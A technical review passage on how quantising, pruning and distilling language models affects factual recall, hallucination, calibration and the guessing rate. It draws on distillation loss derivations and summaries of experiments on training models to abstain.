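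The loss was much larger in Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments, where models with 4-bit weights held only about a third as much knowledge as the originals, although 8-bit weights caused no loss. But those models were filled to capacity with random facts. Ordinary models may have unused capacity, which would explain why they lose less. In a full model, 8-bit weights also store the most knowledge per gigabyte, about 40% more than 4-bit weights.

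All of these studies measure what a model can still recall or do, but not whether a quantised model abstains or guesses when asked about facts it has lost.

### Removing weights or layers

Pruning usually starts with an estimate of how much each part of a model matters, based for example on how active the part is while the model processes a sample of text. The developer removes the parts that seem to matter least, then trains the remaining model so that it recovers. A part that helps with only a handful of rare facts will look useless on almost any sample. Retraining can bring back grammar and common facts, which appear often in the new text, but a rare fact may not appear there.

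*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin et al., 2023) compared how shrinking a model affects its ability to recall facts from pretraining and its ability to use information in the prompt. Recall deteriorated significantly after pruning removed more than about 30% of the weights, but the ability to use the prompt largely survived the removal of 60–70%. Replacing a model with a smaller one instead of pruning it produced the same pattern. A pruned model may therefore do much worse than its parent on closed-book questions but about as well on tasks where the prompt supplies the facts.

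Released models allow a rougher comparison. The table pairs three pruned models with their parent models, again using Jackson and colleagues' March leaderboard. In 2026, Mistral described making the Ministral 3 models by repeatedly pruning and distilling Mistral Small 3.1.

| Parent and pruned model | C (%) | W (%) | g (%) | Right among answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 70 | 85 | 20 |
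| Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, no reasoning | 12 | 58 | 66 | 17 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 15 | 65 | 77 | 19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 12 | 79 | 90 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 38 | 42 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 62 | 67 | 10 |

All three pruned models answer fewer questions correctly than their parents, and a smaller share of the answers they give is correct. For the two Llama models at the bottom, accuracy alone doesn't show most of the loss. Llama 3.2 1B is only one percentage point less accurate than its parent, Llama 3.1 8B. But it gives a definite answer to 69% of the questions, compared with 46% for the parent, and almost all of the extra answers are wrong.

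The guessing rate fell in NVIDIA's model and rose in Mistral's and Meta's. Pruning alone can't explain that difference, because all three companies also put the pruned models through new post-training. NVIDIA's results change again when the model's reasoning is on. It then guesses on 76% of the questions it misses and gets 17% of all questions right, nearly as many as its parent, Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 doesn't reason before it answers, so the two models differ in how they answer as well as in size.

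## What happens to factual recall when a student copies its teacher's probabilities?

Copying a teacher's probabilities can help a student learn facts early in training but slow that learning later. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found that small students that copied during pretraining recalled more facts than ordinarily trained models of the same size, while those that copied during mid-training recalled fewer. Reasoning improved at both stages. Factual recall probably suffers in mid-training because the facts a student still lacks by then are mostly ones its teacher is uncertain about, and an uncertain teacher's probabilities provide a weak training signal.

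### The loss

Probability distillation, which Google used for Gemma 3, changes the loss, the number that training is meant to lower. In ordinary training, the loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_S, where p_S is the probability the student gives to the token that comes next in the text. If the text is "Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810" and the year is one token, a student that gives 1810 a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0 on that token, and one that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 0.05.

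Distillation adds a term for the distance between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × KL divergence

The weight α ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the student's training is ordinary, and at 1, the student is trained only to match the teacher's probabilities, regardless of which token the text contains.

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. Forward KL sums p_T × log(p_T / p_S) over all tokens, where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S is the student's. Each log ratio is weighted by the teacher's probability, so the penalty is largest when the student assigns low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL sums p_S × log(p_S / p_T) instead, which mainly penalises the student for assigning high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

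A student large enough to match its teacher exactly would bring both to zero. A small one has to compromise. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, explain that forward KL often makes such a student spread its probability too widely, even over tokens that make no sense, while reverse KL makes it concentrate on the teacher's main choices. Suppose a teacher can't decide between 1810 and 1812:

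| | 1810 | 1812 | Any other year | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | | |
| Student that spreads | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Student that picks one | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The student that spreads its probability across several years has the lower forward KL, and the student that picks one year has the lower reverse KL. Both can produce false dates, because the first gives 30% of its probability to years that the teacher had almost ruled out, and the second is far more confident than its teacher.

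### An unsure teacher halves the lesson

Each training step raises the score that the student gives the correct token. In ordinary training the size of this push is 1 − p_S, so it is large when the student doesn't know the token and fades as it learns. He and colleagues derive the equivalent for distillation with forward KL. If p_T is the teacher's probability for the correct token, and nobody rescales the probabilities first (a "temperature" of 1), it is

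push = (1 − α) × (1 − p_S) + α × (p_T − p_S)

Take a student that gives 1810 a probability of 0.05, with α at 0.5:

| Training | Push on the correct token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 |
| Distillation, teacher at 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Distillation, teacher at 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Distillation, teacher at 0.05 | 0.48 |

The student is trained toward the correct answer almost as strongly as in ordinary training if the teacher is confident in that answer. If the teacher is no more confident than the student, the KL term adds nothing, and the training signal toward the answer is only half as strong as usual.

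The push turns negative once the student's probability exceeds (1 − α) + α × p_T, which is 0.525 when the teacher's probability is 0.05. If a student already gave 1810 a probability of 0.60, distillation would lower it, whereas ordinary training would keep raising it towards 1. He and colleagues suggest that this matters most in mid-training, when a student may already know facts that its teacher is unsure of.

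Their experiments used a temperature of 2, which flattens both sets of probabilities before comparing them and doubles the weight of the difference. The exact numbers therefore differ from those in the table, and a teacher that stays confident after the flattening can push the student harder than the text alone. The relative size of the pushes matters more than their absolute size, because the training algorithm, AdamW, largely cancels out any change that scales all updates equally. The student learns obscure facts less well because the push on them shrinks while the push on other material, such as arithmetic, stays strong.

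### Pretraining against mid-training

He and colleagues used OLMo-2, a model family whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The students had about 1 billion parameters, and the teachers were finished chat models with 1, 7 and 13 billion. In the pretraining experiments, students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. In the mid-training experiments, they started from a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on 60 billion more. Both stages used the same mix of web text, Wikipedia, scientific papers, mathematics and instructions, so a difference in the text can't explain the results.

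In pretraining, forward KL with a moderate α tended to improve both reasoning and recall with every teacher. At higher values of α, recall began to fall, especially with reverse KL.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) also found that distillation helps in pretraining. Most of the 24 teachers tested, which varied in size and amount of training, improved a student of 1.7 billion parameters. Even a teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed raised average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.5% relative to ordinary training. These were mostly multiple-choice tests, so they are weak evidence of whether a student can produce a fact unaided.

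In mid-training, no combination of teacher size, α and KL direction beat ordinary training on recall. The next table gives average scores, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter teacher, with α at 0.5 in the two KL rows. Recall covers three closed-book tests (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA). Reasoning covers six tests, half of them variants of school mathematics problems.

| Student | Recall after mid-training | Reasoning after mid-training | Recall after post-training | Reasoning after post-training |
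|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3 | 26.1 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| Forward KL | 29.0 | 36.1 | 27.4 | 45.7 |
| Reverse KL | 28.5 | 38.8 | 27.2 | 44.4 |
| Switch Distillation | 29.3 | 44.7 | 28.2 | 50.6 |

All four students scored 27.2% on recall and 10.5% on reasoning at the start of mid-training, so distillation slowed the learning of facts without reversing it. Distillation with forward KL improved recall a little under three fifths as much as ordinary training did.

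A vendor could easily miss this loss, because forward KL beat ordinary training on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. On MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, forward KL scored 49.5% and ordinary training 43.6%. The starting model had scored 27%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, although it had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. Much of the gain in mid-training may therefore come from learning how to handle multiple-choice questions.

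### Which facts the student misses

The larger teachers did not lack the facts. The 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged about 41% on the recall tests, far above any student. He et al. looked instead at its entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy means the model is nearly certain of the next token.

Teachers predicted mathematics and instructions with much more confidence than general text. A random mathematics or instruction token had lower entropy than a random general-text token 74–83% of the time, depending on the teacher's size and stage of training. The pattern was slightly weaker in models from four other releases, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. When entropy was low, the teacher's top choice also matched the real text more often.

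The researchers then sorted the answers to the recall questions into five groups by the teacher's entropy and checked which ones a student had learned in pretraining without any distillation. It had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group, where the teacher was most confident, and 5% of those in the highest-entropy group. A fact that is hard for the teacher is usually hard for the student too, probably because it was rare in both models' training data. The student has therefore learned most of the easy facts before mid-training begins. For the highest-entropy group, the measured push under distillation was about half that of ordinary training, close to the figure for the least confident teacher in the worked example.

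This also explains why the same method helps in pretraining. A student trained from scratch still has to learn all the easy facts, and the teacher's predictions on those are confident. Forward KL beat ordinary training on the two lowest-entropy groups but had no advantage on the harder ones.

Switch Distillation, the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, uses the teacher's predictions only where they are most certain. In each batch, the student trains with reverse KL on the 20% of tokens with the lowest teacher entropy, and with ordinary training on the real text for the rest. This method had the best reasoning scores and kept about 97% of the recall of ordinary training. Choosing the 20% at random instead lowered reasoning by 6.5 points and recall by 0.8.

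After post-training, the gap in recall between forward KL and ordinary training almost vanished, and Switch Distillation moved slightly ahead. The ordinary student lost its lead mostly because it forgot more during post-training, dropping 2.8 points compared with 1.6 for forward KL and 1.1 for Switch Distillation. Switch Distillation's lead is weak evidence of better recall, because the method did not beat its strongest rival by a statistically significant margin on any of the three tests.

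The larger, 13-billion-parameter teacher generally produced weaker students than the 7-billion-parameter one, although its students had slightly higher recall after post-training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a "capacity gap", in which improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse, and Lu and Liu found something similar in pretraining.

The study's main weakness is that both students are far smaller than most commercial models. The second student, a 360-million-parameter model from another family, SmolLM2, showed the same pattern, but the results were noisier.

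### Fewer unsupported statements in summaries

Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* that copying a teacher's probabilities should reduce hallucination. Ordinary training treats one token as right and all others as wrong. If the training text reads "The student did well in physics", then "maths" counts as wrong, even though it would also fit. They argue that a model that learns to put all its probability on "physics" becomes overconfident, whereas a teacher's probabilities give some weight to both words.

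This argument and the finding on recall concern different kinds of uncertainty. A teacher may spread its probability because several words would fit, as after "The student did well in", and that spread is useful information for the student. It may also spread its probability because it hasn't learned which single word is correct, as after "Eliot, Maine, dates from". Minimizing KL divergence trains the student to match the teacher's spread in both cases.

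Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, make a similar distinction between positions where the next token must be exact and positions where it can vary. They find that training on a single token works better in exact positions, while training on the full set of probabilities works better in flexible ones. They tested reasoning and coding, but a founding year is clearly an exact position. Results from a variant of Switch Distillation are consistent with this. When He and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single top choice, recall rose by 1.3 points, but reasoning fell by 6.4 points.

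To test their idea on a grounded task, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three students on general instructions, with and without a larger teacher from the same family. The students then summarised news articles from two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and the BBC's XSUM. A Vectara model scored whether the article supported each summary. A separate classifier, the "factual rate", estimated the same thing from how much the student attended to the article while writing. The table shows changes in percentage points at the strongest distillation setting for each student.

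| Student | Vectara score, CNN/Daily Mail | Vectara score, XSUM | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.4 | +2.4 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.3 | +1.7 | −2.7 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.2 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +2.0 |

All three students improved on the Vectara score, most clearly on XSUM, but half of the factual-rate results got worse. Most of these changes are no larger than the variation between training runs, which was often one or two points and reached about four for some factual rates. The study's third measure, ROUGE-L, counts words shared with a reference summary. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) notes that ROUGE-L cannot detect hallucination, and nobody checked the summaries by hand.

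In one published example, two student models received an article about the rugby player Josh Strauss joining Sale Sharks. The ordinary student wrote a history of the club unrelated to the article. The distilled student summarised the transfer but added that the contract was for two years, which the article doesn't mention. In a grounded task this is a hallucination, although Nguyen and colleagues count it as a minor refinement.

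The evidence therefore supports at most a small improvement in faithfulness to a document. The study did not test closed-book questions, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

### Less memorised text

A distilled student also reproduces less of its training text word for word. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a large teacher on a million passages of web text. They then trained two copies of a smaller model on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and one on the teacher's probabilities alone (α = 1, temperature 2). They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens of it, produced the next 50 exactly.

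| Family | Teacher (%) | Ordinary small model (%) | Distilled small model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (12B to 1.4B) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-2 (7B to 1B) | 8.90 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-3 (8B to 1.7B) | 3.45 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

In an experiment closer to pretraining, the figure was 0.27% for an ordinary Pythia model and 0.06% for a distilled one, even though the distilled model was trained on the text five times. The distilled students were also better at predicting new text, so they had not simply learned less.

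Nearly all the passages that the Pythia student memorised had also been memorised by both its teacher and the ordinary small model. These easy passages compressed well, so they were probably repetitive. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not.

Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to capacity. The ordinary small model put high probability on difficult passages while its entropy there remained high, which they call "forced memorization". The distilled student could remain uncertain about them. This differs from the mechanism in mid-training, because the teacher was confident about these passages. At a temperature of 1, a confident teacher's probabilities would push the student toward the exact text almost as strongly as ordinary training does. The temperature may account for part of the effect, since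 raising it reduced memorisation further. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more weight, and Zhan and colleagues found that much of the KL divergence already comes from common words such as "the" in places where they don't belong. A small student trained to match the probabilities of those words has less capacity left to memorise exact passages.

Recall tests are better evidence of how many facts a distilled student knows than tests of memorised text. Reproducing 50 tokens fails if a single comma is wrong, while a date needs only a token or two, and a model can learn a fact from several differently worded passages without memorising any of them. In the recall tests of He and colleagues, forward KL lowered recall by about 4% in relative terms, far less than the fall of more than half in memorised text. The results may still agree on facts that appear only once or twice in the training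 text. To learn those, a model has to fit something it can't predict, and in both studies distillation weakened that kind of learning.

### Confidence and guessing

A student that copies all of its teacher's probabilities should be well calibrated, but common shortcuts can prevent this. Storing a probability for every possible token takes a lot of space (OLMo-2 has about 100,000 tokens), so developers may keep only the largest few. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) shows that the student then becomes overconfident in those tokens. If a teacher's top three tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the developer discards the rest, the student learns 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Calibration gets worse as the developer keeps fewer tokens.

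On-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, also causes problems. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this method raises accuracy but leaves models severely overconfident, because the teacher's guidance draws on information that the student won't have in use. Teachers can also steer students towards errors. Zhan and colleagues compared right and wrong answers by the same small Qwen 3 student on SuperGPQA, a difficult knowledge test. The loss was lower for the wrong answer on 60–66% of the questions, and this share was highest with the largest teacher.

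Developers can also use distillation to make a student more cautious. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher to train a small model to judge how reliable its claims are and commit only to those it can support. Distillation can therefore make a student more or less cautious, depending on the teacher and on what the developer trains the student to copy.

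Recall, faithfulness to a document, calibration and the guessing rate (g) are separate outcomes, so a student can improve on one and get worse on another. A student that gives 1810 a probability of 0.30 and every other year less will still usually write 1810, unless post-training has taught it to abstain when its confidence is low. No study cited here measures g in a commercial model, and He and colleagues report only the share of correct answers.

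Their figures put an upper limit on how much the loss of recall could add to hallucination. After mid-training, the student trained with forward KL answered 8.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and the ordinary student answered 8.7%. Even if both guessed at every question they couldn't answer, distillation would add only 0.3 points to the error rate. On TriviaQA, which has easier questions, it would add 2.8 points. The difference in guessing between Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5 made a 23-point difference on AA-Omniscience.

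## Does training on a larger model's answers teach a small one to guess?

Training on a larger model's answers can teach a small model to guess, because the larger model gives definite answers to questions that the small one can't answer. In a direct test with two LLaMA models, this training roughly doubled the small model's wrong answers, but it added as many right answers as wrong ones. The number of "I don't know" answers in the training text probably matters more than the size of the model that wrote it.

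### The mismatch argument

Text distillation trains the student model on the teacher model's written answers, without information about the teacher's confidence in them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that training on written answers encourages hallucination when those answers contain facts the model lacks. Leo Gao had made a similar argument in 2021.

The mismatch between what the teacher knows and what the student knows can go in either direction. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) uses the example of a question about where horse racing's Breeders' Cup took place in 1988. If the teacher knows the answer, Churchill Downs, and the student doesn't, the student trains on an answer it has no way to work out. The easiest thing for it to learn is that such questions call for the name of a racecourse, so it will name one when asked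 about another year.

If the student knows the answer but the teacher doesn't and writes "I don't know", the student learns to withhold a fact it has. With a larger teacher this is rare, and it is common for only the teacher to know the answer. On balance, then, a larger teacher's answers should push the student towards guessing.

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such models with up to 13 billion parameters. Human raters found their answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. The models copied ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy. This fits the mismatch argument but is weak evidence for it, because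 a small model knows less than ChatGPT whatever it trains on.

### What a student learns when it lacks the fact

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the argument more directly on Llama 2 7B. They sampled 12 answers to each TriviaQA question from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the same training set:

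- Every question came with its correct answer.
- Familiar questions came with the correct answer and unfamiliar ones with "I don't know".
- The same number of "I don't know" labels went to questions chosen at random.

On new questions, the first model gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar, while the second abstained more often. The third abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The abstentions in the training set therefore have to be on questions that this particular model can't answer, however many abstentions there are.

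Kang and colleagues explain this as a kind of blind guess. Learning thousands of unfamiliar facts one by one is hard, but a model can lower its loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. In a multiple-choice experiment, they made the answer to every unfamiliar question in the training set either B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% B and 50% C.

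The account gives a rough prediction for distillation. Suppose a student knows the answers to 40 of 100 training questions. Its teacher knows 50, including 38 of those 40, and writes "I don't know" for the rest. The teacher then answers 12 of the 60 questions the student can't, so the student should learn to guess on about 20% of unfamiliar questions, if it samples its answers from its own probabilities. If the teacher instead knows 80, including all 40, the figure rises to 67%. With a teacher that never abstains, it is 100%. A teacher that abstains exactly when it doesn't know the answer can therefore still produce a student that guesses a lot, if the teacher knows much more than the student.

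### Learning new facts can damage old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning a model on unknown facts affects the facts it already knows. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions made from Wikidata, such as who founded an organisation. To check what the model knew, they asked each question with 10 different prompts and recorded the most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They then sorted the facts into four groups and fine-tuned the model on equally large sets from each.

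The table gives the percentage of test questions the model then answered correctly. "Early" means after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when performance peaked, and "late" means after 50 passes, when the model had memorised the whole set. "Well-known" facts are test facts that the original model always got right.

| Original model's answers to the training questions | All, early | All, late | Well-known, early | Well-known, late |
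|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The model learned unknown facts slowly, so they did little harm early on. By the end, a model trained only on unknown facts failed on 44% of the facts it had once known well. In mixed training sets, the damage was close to linear:

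accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × known − 8.3 × unknown

Here "known" and "unknown" are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. The fit is good (R² = 0.86).

The new errors are a loss of accuracy (C), though Gekhman and colleagues call them hallucinations. A model fine-tuned on a set in which half the facts were unknown to it answered every test question both early and late in training, so its guessing rate (g) stayed at 100%.

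They suggest that the model had learned a habit of answering even when it didn't know the answer, since training on some kinds of question also made its answers to unrelated kinds worse. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the drop in accuracy but attributed it mainly to a different cause. When they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other well-known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak.

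To find the cause, they taught the model up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had labels built from real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model's score on facts about real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million name-like labels, but by at most 4 after it learned a million codes. With 10,000 places, the loss grew steadily from 2 to 10 points as the labels became more like names.

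A general habit of guessing or a shortage of capacity should have done similar damage in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. A training step that links Bergadena to Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how much the representations of Bergadena and Milan overlap.

This explains why a student loses facts, but it doesn't show whether the student becomes more likely to guess. The test questions covered only facts that the model already knew, whereas the mismatch argument is mostly about questions it could never answer. The experiments of Kang and colleagues remain better evidence about those questions.

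*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged the model's knowledge of individuals from pretraining, and that mixing old facts back in helped only partly. Ordinary training text causes a smaller loss. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Its accuracy on factual questions fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, although it had been higher partway through training.

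### A direct test with a larger teacher

Wee and Baghdadi used LLaMA 7B as the student and LLaMA 13B as the larger model. Each model answered the TriviaQA training questions. They then built a training set for each model, pairing every question with the correct answer if the model had got it right and with "I don't know" if it hadn't. They fine-tuned the 7B model on each set and tested it on 17,524 new questions.

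The table averages their results after one, two, three, four and five passes through the training set. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the 7B model's training labels | Correct (C) | Wrong (W) | Abstained (A) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answers | 40.2 | 4.0 | 55.8 | 6.7 |
| The 13B model's answers | 44.7 | 8.5 | 46.8 | 15.4 |

With the larger model's labels, the student gave between 44% and 234% more wrong answers, depending on the number of passes. Wee and Baghdadi take this as confirmation of the mismatch hypothesis. The student did guess more, as the hypothesis predicts, but on average it gave 787 more right answers as well as 787 more wrong ones. Its Net Score (correct minus wrong answers) therefore stayed at 36, so the larger model's labels did no harm by that measure.

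The student must have been able to answer many of the questions that its own labels had taught it not to answer. Those labels came from a single attempt at each question, so a fact the model recalled only some of the time could easily be labeled "I don't know".

The experiment also lacks an important control for the number of abstentions in the training data. The 13B model made fewer mistakes, so the training set based on its answers contained fewer "I don't know" labels. The student may have abstained less because it saw fewer abstentions, because they fell on the wrong questions, or both. A third training set, with the 7B model's own labels but as few abstentions as the 13B set, would help separate these explanations.

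The results are noisy as well. With the 13B labels, the number of wrong answers went from 1,459 after three passes to 2,150 after four and 1,134 after five. The experiment used only one pair of models, and the larger was less than twice the size of the smaller. Every definite answer in the training sets was correct, so the experiment leaves out the false statements that a real teacher would write.

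Even the higher guessing rate, 15%, is low compared with most commercial models' rates on AA-Omniscience, though the questions differ. Both students were trained on many examples of abstaining. The PaLM model, which was trained on none in its main experiments, never abstained. Leaving all abstentions out of the training text therefore seems to matter far more than taking them from a somewhat larger model.

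### Do students inherit particular errors?

A student could also copy its teacher's false statements. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li looks for signs of this by comparing models' wrong answers to 400 questions about rare facts. For each pair of models, he calculates how often they gave the same wrong answer to the questions both got wrong, excluding refusals. There are many possible wrong answers for an obscure founding year, so unrelated models should rarely give the same one.

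Models that share weights gave the same wrong answer on 30–55% of these questions. For models from different vendors, the average was 2% and the median was zero, counting only pairs with at least ten shared misses. The table shows some individual pairs.

| Pair | Both wrong | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 41 | 23 |
| ERNIE 4.5 and Llama 3 70B | 12 | 6 |
| ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-4o | 13 | 6 |
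| ERNIE 4.5 and Mistral Small 24B | 15 | 6 |
| ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen-Max | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 | 12 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 35 | 4 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B and Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | 1 |

The most striking case is Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which shares 36–50% of its errors with four models from four other vendors. Li would expect this pattern if Baidu had trained ERNIE on a mixture of other models' outputs.

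The counts are very small, though. Six matches out of 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 21% and 79%. The four comparisons may also depend on the same few questions, because the other models share errors with each other. Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small, for example, gave the same wrong answer on 3 of 12 questions.

Six matches out of 12 are probably not pure coincidence. If every question had a 2% chance of a match, that result would be very unlikely to occur even once among the roughly 14,000 pairs Li tested. But some questions have a tempting wrong answer, and two models may have learned the same mistake from the same web page. Two models that answer correctly would also appear to share an error if the reference answer were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 agrees with GPT-5 on 5 of 12 errors and with its own predecessor on none of 15, so one pair is not enough to infer a model's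 ancestry.

The test can also miss real relationships. NVIDIA made Llama Nemotron Super 49B by pruning and distilling Llama 3.3 70B, yet the two share only one error in 29. Li suggests that heavy post-training hides the overlap by changing how a model words its wrong answers. DeepSeek made its distilled Llama by training Llama 3.3 on text generated by R1. The distilled model shares 4 of 35 errors with Llama 3.3, but this comparison can't show whether R1's errors passed to the student. The better-documented cases give little sign that students inherit a large share of their teachers' particular mistakes.

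### Leaving out facts the student lacks

The simplest remedy is to remove unknown facts from the training text. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, the model's best accuracy hardly changed, and long training no longer did much harm. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's final accuracy on other well-known facts was 96% after training on known facts alone, compared with 78% after training on the mixture of known and unknown facts.

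A developer who filters the training data has to test each fact on each student model, which takes 170 answers per question with Gekhman and colleagues' method. Filtering too strictly can also lower accuracy, since training on facts the model sometimes got right worked better than training on facts it always got right (43.6% against 40.5%).

If the student needs the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They train the model briefly on known facts, save a copy, and then penalise the model for drifting from the copy's probabilities while it learns the rest. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones.

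Both remedies protect C, but neither teaches the student to abstain, because a training set of known facts contains no examples of how to respond when a fact is unknown.

### Letting the teacher grade the student's own answers

On-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on text the student has generated, including its mistakes. Developers usually use reverse KL divergence for this.

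*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found that the method passes on very few facts. Tang and Yang fine-tuned a Qwen3-4B teacher on 809 questions about events and other facts from 2026 until it answered 85% of them correctly. When they distilled a student from this teacher on the same questions, its accuracy fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. With a different teacher, trained on competition mathematics, the student improved from 17% to 24% on new problems.

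The reason lies in how reverse KL treats an answer that the student considers unlikely. With forward KL alone, the push on the correct token is p_T − p_S, the teacher's probability minus the student's. With reverse KL it is

push = p_S × (KL + log(p_T / p_S))

Suppose the teacher gives the correct year a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.001, and both divide the rest among the other years in the same proportions. The push toward the correct year is 0.95 with forward KL but only about 0.01 with reverse KL, so reverse KL gives almost no help to a student that has never learned the fact.

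Tang and Yang confirmed this using random tables of digits as invented facts. Switching from reverse to forward KL raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on new tables from 11% to 54%, and Gemma 2 2B's from 33% to 94%. Whether the student or the teacher had written the text made almost no difference.

On-policy distillation with reverse KL should therefore avoid much of the damage from memorising new facts, but it doesn't remove the mismatch. A teacher that knows an answer gives little probability to "I don't know", so it can't show the student when to abstain on questions that only the student finds hard. In the digit experiment, the student set out its steps exactly as the teacher would but filled in wrong values, such as 0135 instead of 8135. The task gave it no option to abstain, and Tang and Yang report only accuracy, so we can't tell from their results how the method changes g.

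A similar mismatch caused the overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues found. Their teacher was a copy of the student that could also see extra information, such as a worked solution. On science questions, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31% to 49% and its average stated confidence from 90% to 97%. When they replaced the confidence in the training examples with the share of the student's own attempts that had succeeded, the student's average confidence fell to 38%, about 12 points below its accuracy.

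That correction works because the training target is based on what the student can do. Without it, a student may not be well calibrated even when its teacher is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on models that carry out multi-step tasks, found no study testing whether on-policy distillation narrows this gap in calibration between student and teacher.

### Passing on abstention

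Relabeling unknown facts as "I don't know", a form of refusal tuning, affects guessing much more. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half the facts were unknown. The table shows the results at the early stopping point, as percentages calculated from the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those questions.

| Labels for unknown facts | Correct (C) | Wrong (W) | Abstained (A) | g |
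|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 100 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 35 |

The model avoided about five wrong answers for each right answer it lost. Long training also no longer made its answers less reliable, as 61.8% of them were correct both early and late in training.

Long answers usually mix true and false claims, so abstaining from the whole question is a poor solution. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo and colleagues first had the student reason about a question, then used a search engine to check the claims in each step. They labelled each step as reliable or unreliable and had GPT-5 remove or soften the parts of the answer that came from unreliable steps. They trained the student on the labelled reasoning and revised answers, then used on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher to refine the student's judgement.

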